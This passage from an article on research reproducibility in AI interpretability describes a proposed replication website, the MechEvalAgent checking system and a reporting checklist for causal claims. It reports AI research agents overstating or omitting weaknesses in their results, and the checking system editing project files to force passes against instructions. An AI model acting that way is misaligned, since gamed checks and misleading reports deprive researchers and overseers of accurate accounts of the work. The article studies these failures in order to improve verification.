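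Their proposal, published at the 2026 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, is a website where researchers would post replications, failed experiments and criticisms that don't justify a full paper. Users would debate possible guidelines there and revise them as evidence accumulates. The site would also record which assumptions and experiments each claim depends on, so readers could see which claims are in doubt when an assumption proves false.

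Critics might say that standards would discourage new methods or are premature in such a young field. Lan and colleagues answer that the guidelines should cover only minimal requirements and stay open to revision, and that passing them shouldn't count as proof of quality. A bigger obstacle is that the site needs many active users, and Lan and colleagues haven't recruited any yet. Researchers also get little credit for checking other people's work, although public profiles of reviews and replications might help.

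Automated checking doesn't depend on volunteers in the same way. In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) introduce MechEvalAgent, an AI system that reads an interpretability study, runs its code, tries to reproduce the results and tests whether they generalise. They tried it on 30 projects, 20 by AI research agents and 10 by people. Human experts using the same checklist as the system found 87 failures. The system found 67 of these and 51 others.

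When Bai and colleagues prevented the system from running the code or gave it only the written report, its agreement with the experts fell from over 80% to about 45% on average. In one project, an AI agent said its results strongly supported a circuit that retained −4.2% of the model's performance. In another, the report didn't mention that the agent had calculated a key metric on only the first 20 examples.

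The system found at least one reproducibility problem in over 90% of projects. This doesn't mean that 90% of published findings are wrong, because most of the projects were AI-generated, some failures were as minor as repeated code, and a project failed a check if it failed in any of three attempts. Only one expert, an author of the study, reviewed each project. The system sometimes edited a project's files to justify a pass, despite instructions not to, so Bai and colleagues restricted its access.

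Automated checks are very useful because they are fast. The experts took 2.2 hours per project on average, while the system usually took under 30 minutes for AI-generated projects and about an hour for human-written ones. Human reviewers remain necessary because the system missed 20 failures, including a project that presented a result from one translation task as an average over several.

### What a causal claim should report

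- What the component is supposed to do, and which assumptions connect the measured effect to that claim.
- The exact intervention, including its strength or replacement value, and a check that the code changes only the intended activity.
- What varied between runs, how many runs were independent, and whether the data were separate from those used to choose the component.
- The effect in raw units with a confidence interval, and the standard deviation used for any d.
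- The smallest effect of interest, and whether the researcher chose it before seeing the data.
- How the researcher chose the matched controls, and the full range of their effects.
- How many components, metrics and settings the researcher tried, how the analysis corrected for them, and when data collection stopped.
- The share of runs in which the effect had the expected sign.
- The code, data and exact version of the model.
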